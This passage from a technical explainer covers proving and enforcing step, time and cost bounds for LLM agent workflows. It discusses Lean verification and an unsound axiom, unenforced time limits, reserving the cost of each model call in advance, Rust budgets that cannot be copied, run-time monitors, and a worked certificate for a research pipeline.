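This layer depends on an axiom called LLMExec. As written in the Lean code, it guarantees that if a step's preconditions hold, some result satisfies its postconditions, but not that the language model will produce that result. If the verifying agent's postcondition is that the draft is accepted, the axiom guarantees only that acceptance is possible. A termination proof has to cover every answer the agent might give.

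The axiom is also too broad because it applies to any definable step, including one with no preconditions and a postcondition that nothing can satisfy. For such a step, the axiom implies that an impossible result exists, so Lean would accept a proof of any statement, including a false bound on the number of steps. The library's ordinary checks can still find defects, but an auditor should also run Lean's `#print axioms` command to see which axioms a theorem depends on, and reject any proof of a bound that uses LLMExec.

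The third layer checks the record of a finished run against the postconditions. Of the 1,460 postconditions, 1,302 had a precise definition, and Lean or an ordinary program checks these. A language model judges the other 158, such as whether there is enough evidence that a bug fix is complete. The results apply only to the run that was checked.

The three layers do not establish that a workflow halts or how many steps it can take. The second layer uses invariants for loops, which are conditions that stay true on every pass, however many passes there are. One workflow that answers multiple-choice questions about research papers fails verification even though it is easy to bound. Its only loop runs at most three times, and a run has at most 15 steps that call a language model. It fails because it judges the answer options one after another in the same conversation, so earlier judgments can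 influence later ones.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether workflows that pass the second layer perform better. From 40 generated workflows for each kind of task, they picked three that passed and three that failed, and ran them with five language models:

| Task | Success rate, passing workflows | Success rate, failing workflows |
|---|---|---|
| 50 hard programming problems | 58.3% | 43.5% |
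| 100 questions about AI papers | 36.6% | 27.5% |

Each group had only three workflows, so the difference could have other causes. In a second, more direct test, GPT-5.2's success rate rose from 52% to 62% after the researchers repaired the defect found with Lean in one programming workflow. The checks therefore seem useful for finding design mistakes, but these results are about task success and give no evidence about termination or cost.

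### Limits that nothing enforced

After proving bounds for their own engine, Bhardwaj and colleagues found several places where the program did not match the proof. All 69 of the engine's loop configurations declared a time limit. The engine validated this limit, displayed it before the run and recorded it in the log, but compared it with the elapsed time only before each attempt. A loop with a limit of 120 seconds could therefore spend more than 300 seconds on a single attempt before an unrelated default setting stopped it.

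Nothing enforced the limits, so nobody had noticed that most of them were unrealistic. Of the 69 configurations, 65 allowed 60 seconds for ten attempts. The tests always passed because they used a demonstration worker that needed about 0.4 seconds per attempt. When the researchers timed 31 turns by real agents, the median was 48 seconds and the longest was 271. They now allow 90 seconds per permitted attempt, plus reserve time for the agent to write a summary before it stops.

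The time limit does not cover the gate, which checks the worker's output. The gate has a separate timeout, which the engine sets to the same value by default, so a run with a declared limit of 120 seconds can take up to 240.

Other faults also made proved properties fail in practice:

- The engine was supposed to stop a loop after several attempts without progress. For most kinds of worker, it compared the files with a copy made before the first attempt, so one early change made every later attempt look productive.
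- A theorem about detecting edits to the log assumed that each entry contained a hash, or digital fingerprint, of the one before. For four releases, the engine wrote no such hashes.
- A proof about the time reserve required it to be less than half the time limit, but the code allowed exactly half. The developers had copied the expected value in their test from the code, so the test passed.

While writing out the procedure for their paper, the researchers noticed that only one of the three safeguards behind the termination proof had a test. One of the untested safeguards was the repair count in the stored log, which survives a crash. The test they later wrote for it ran forever when they removed the count. A test of a termination safeguard therefore needs its own deadline, and a missed deadline needs its own label so that nobody mistakes it for a network problem.

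Bhardwaj and colleagues recommend asking, for every declared limit, which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces it. If there is no such test, the limit may be declared but not enforced. Their engine now has such a test for the time limit. Without the enforcement code, a run with a two-second limit takes 60.1 seconds, and the test fails.

An auditor can also compare finished runs with the bound, provided the log distinguishes attempts from other events. When a loop reaches its cap of ten attempts, the engine adds an eleventh row to note that it stopped. Each row also records whether the worker ran, so the auditor doesn't mistake the eleventh row for an extra attempt.

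The hashes don't protect the last row, which holds the final result, because no later entry contains its hash. They also don't protect against someone who can rewrite the whole file, since that person can recalculate every hash. To detect either kind of change, the auditor needs a copy of the final hash stored where the run cannot write.

### Reserving the cost before each call

A program can enforce a limit on attempts by checking a counter, because each attempt adds exactly one. It learns the cost of a model call only afterwards, when it may already have exceeded its budget. The remedy is to reserve the highest possible cost in advance:

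1. Calculate the most that the next call can cost.
2. If less than that is available, refuse the call. Otherwise, move the amount from "available" to "reserved".
3. Make the call.
4. Move the actual cost from "reserved" to "spent", and return the rest to "available".

Available, reserved and spent money always add up to the original budget *B*. The available and reserved amounts can't be negative, so spending never exceeds *B*, provided that no call costs more than its reservation. The program must also check that enough money is available and reserve it in one operation, so that no other agent can use the same money in between.

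Suppose the budget is 10 cents and each call could cost as much as 4 cents. After seven calls that cost 1 cent each, 3 cents remain. The program refuses the eighth call because it could cost 4 cents, although it would probably have cost only 1.

Khan compared this method with five common setups on an agent that kept retrying, with a budget of 2 cents. All five exceeded the budget in each of 30 runs, but Khan's *Token Budgets* library never did. Three of the setups limited only steps or turns. The other two tracked spending but checked it after each call, so they allowed the call that crossed the limit. The language model ran at temperature zero, which makes repeated runs nearly identical, so the 30 runs of each setup provide little more evidence than one. In a separate test of 160 runs at four temperature settings, the library never exceeded its budget.

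Refunds add the assumption that the provider correctly reports how many tokens a call used. If the report is too low, the program returns money that it has already spent. A report may also be missing when the program cancels a reply halfway through. Khan notes that a program that never takes refunds doesn't need this assumption, but its budget runs out sooner.

Khan's library reserves money for each call based on a cautious estimate, typically four to six times the actual cost. Across 5,190 calls, the mean ratio of estimate to actual cost was 6.2 and the median was 2.5. In a test with Rig, an agent framework written in Rust, the library had a budget of 5 cents for 40 tasks. It completed 22, refused 18 and spent 4.04 cents, leaving almost a fifth of the budget unused. Asking the provider for an exact count of the prompt's tokens brings the reservation close to the actual cost, but adds about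 one to two seconds to every call.

### Budgets that cannot be copied

Reservations fail if several agents can use the same money. In Khan's demonstration, a supervisor starts three agents with a shared budget of 60 units, each worth a thousandth of a cent. Each agent checks the budget, calls the language model, and records the cost of 23 units when the reply arrives. All three check before any has recorded a cost, so all three proceed and together spend 69 units. This is a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which parallel steps happen.

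*Token Budgets* prevents it with Rust's ownership rules. The library represents a budget as a value that the program can't copy. Spending from a budget uses up the old value and returns a new one with the remainder. Splitting a budget uses up the original and returns two smaller ones that add up to the same amount. If a supervisor's code gives the same budget to two agents, the compiler rejects the program. Khan wrote three versions of the careless program in Rust, and none compiled.

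The results for the careless program and its alternatives were as follows:

| Version | Budget | Calls allowed | Spent | Runs over budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python, shared counter without a lock | 60 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 30 of 30 |
| Python, shared counter with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 23 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate budgets | 60 | 0 of 3 | 0 | 0 of 30 |
| Rust, separate budgets | 100 | 3 of 3 | 69 | 0 of 30 |
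| Rust, shared budget with a lock | 60 | 1 of 3 | 1 | 0 of 30 |

A lock lets only one agent at a time check and reserve money. Khan's abstract mentions three careful alternatives with no overspending, but the results list four, and three of those need caveats. When 60 units are split into separate budgets, each of the three agents receives 20. One call is estimated at 31 units, so the library refuses all three calls and no agent does any work. With 100 units, all three agents finish, but the careless program would also have stayed within that budget. The last version used a much shorter prompt, so its spending isn't comparable.

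The failed compilations are therefore better evidence for the Rust library than its zeros in the table. A Python developer can get the same protection from a lock but may forget to add one. The advantage also disappears with only one agent, where a four-line Python counter with the same estimates stayed within the budget in all 30 runs, as the library did.

These guarantees apply to Rust source code within one process. Khan has not proved that the compiled program preserves them, and estimates that the proof would take one person about a year. The library also can't stop code from calling the provider directly, and it can't coordinate agents on different servers.

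### Agent Contracts and run-time monitors

Agent Contracts, a framework by Ye and Tan, also refuses calls that could exceed a budget, but it checks them at run time. According to Khan, it covers several resources at once and has rules to ensure the limits of delegated tasks add up correctly. In Khan's comparison, which used a 2-cent budget, Agent Contracts, *Token Budgets* and a Python counter with a lock all allowed one call and refused the second. In another test, Agent Contracts' own wrapper for model calls failed in every trial, so Khan used only its contract definitions and wrote the enforcement separately. That test is therefore little evidence of how well the framework itself enforces budgets.

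A run-time monitor compares the events of a run with a stated rule. It can check only the run it observes, whereas a proof covers every run of the model, but it can show that the model is wrong. For the research pipeline, a monitor could replay each logged step as a transition in the Petri net. If the log contains a sixth analysis, which the net does not allow, the program can do something that the model leaves out. The bound then no longer has a valid proof, even if that run cost little.

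If agents run in parallel, a monitor inside one agent has access only to that agent's steps and the information in messages it has received. It can confirm that a payment has approval if the approval message has arrived, but it can't determine how much another agent has spent since that agent's last message. To enforce a shared spending limit, the agents need a central record of spending or separate budgets.

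### A certificate for the research pipeline

The research pipeline allows five analyses and then delivers the latest draft marked "unverified". Research costs at most 2 cents, an analysis 4 cents and a verdict 1 cent. A program for it could look like this:

```python
def run(run_id, question):
    ledger.open(run_id, cents=27)      # error if run_id already exists
    notes = paid(run_id, "research", 2, question)
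    draft = verdict = None
    for attempt in range(5):
        draft = paid(run_id, "analyse", 4, notes, draft, verdict)
        verdict = paid(run_id, "verify", 1, draft)
        if verdict == "accept":
            return draft
    return unverified(draft)

def paid(run_id, step, cents, *inputs):
    ledger.reserve(run_id, cents)      # error if too little is left
    return call_model(step, inputs, timeout=60, retries=0)
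```

The ledger is a database that survives crashes and carries out each operation as a single unit. The function `call_model` shortens its inputs and caps the reply so that no call costs more than the reserved amount. Each analysis receives only the latest draft and verdict, so the prompt doesn't grow with every attempt.

The program takes no refunds. The budget of 27 cents already covers the most expensive run, so refunds would never allow an additional call. Without refunds, the certificate also doesn't depend on the provider reporting usage correctly.

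Comparing the program with the Petri net reveals a gap. Any of the three kinds of call can fail or time out, which ends the run with an error, but the net has no transitions for this. The developer therefore adds a place `failed` and three transitions that lead to it: one from `start`, one from `a` that also uses a fuel token, and one from `v`. With the following weights, every transition lowers the first total by at least 1 and the second by at least its price:

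| Place | `start` | `a` | `v` | `done` | `failed` | `fuel` |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight for steps | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Weight for cents | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |

A failed analysis, for example, removes one token each from `a` and `fuel`. This lowers the first total by 3 and the second by 5, which covers the 4 cents that the provider may still charge. The start marking has one token in `start` and five in `fuel`, so the bounds remain 12 steps and 27 cents.

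If the program crashes, a restart with the same identifier fails at `ledger.open`, so the run can't spend a second budget. The developer should test each safeguard with a simulated language model:

- If the model rejects every draft, the program must make exactly 11 calls and return an unverified report. This test fails if someone removes the limit of five attempts.
- If the budget is only 26 cents, the program must refuse the eleventh call. This test fails if someone removes the reservation.
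- If the model never replies, the run must end after 60 seconds. The test needs a deadline of its own.
- If someone starts a run twice with the same identifier, the second start must fail.

The certificate then reads:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Bound | Each run ends after at most 12 steps, makes at most 11 model calls, costs at most 27 cents and waits at most 11 minutes for replies |
| Object of the proof | The Petri net with five fuel tokens and three transitions for failed calls |
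| Proof and checker | Two sets of weights; a reviewer checks eight transitions for each |
| Link to the code | A line-by-line comparison and four tests, for one recorded version of the code, libraries and settings |
| Assumptions about the program | The ledger works as described, every model call goes through `paid`, and the timeout works |
| Assumptions about the provider | No request costs more than its reservation, even if it fails or the program stops waiting for it |
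| Not covered | The quality of the report, the number of runs, and work that a tool starts outside the program |

Any of these events voids the certificate until someone repeats the affected part of the audit:

- The developer changes the code, a library or a setting.
- The provider raises its prices, or the developer switches to a model that counts tokens differently.
- A step gains a tool that can call a language model or start another run.
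- Someone restores the ledger from an old backup, which may have lost the record of money already spent.
- The log contains a step that the Petri net doesn't allow.

If someone restarts a failed run under a new identifier, the certificate remains valid, but the restart counts as another run and can cost another 27 cents.
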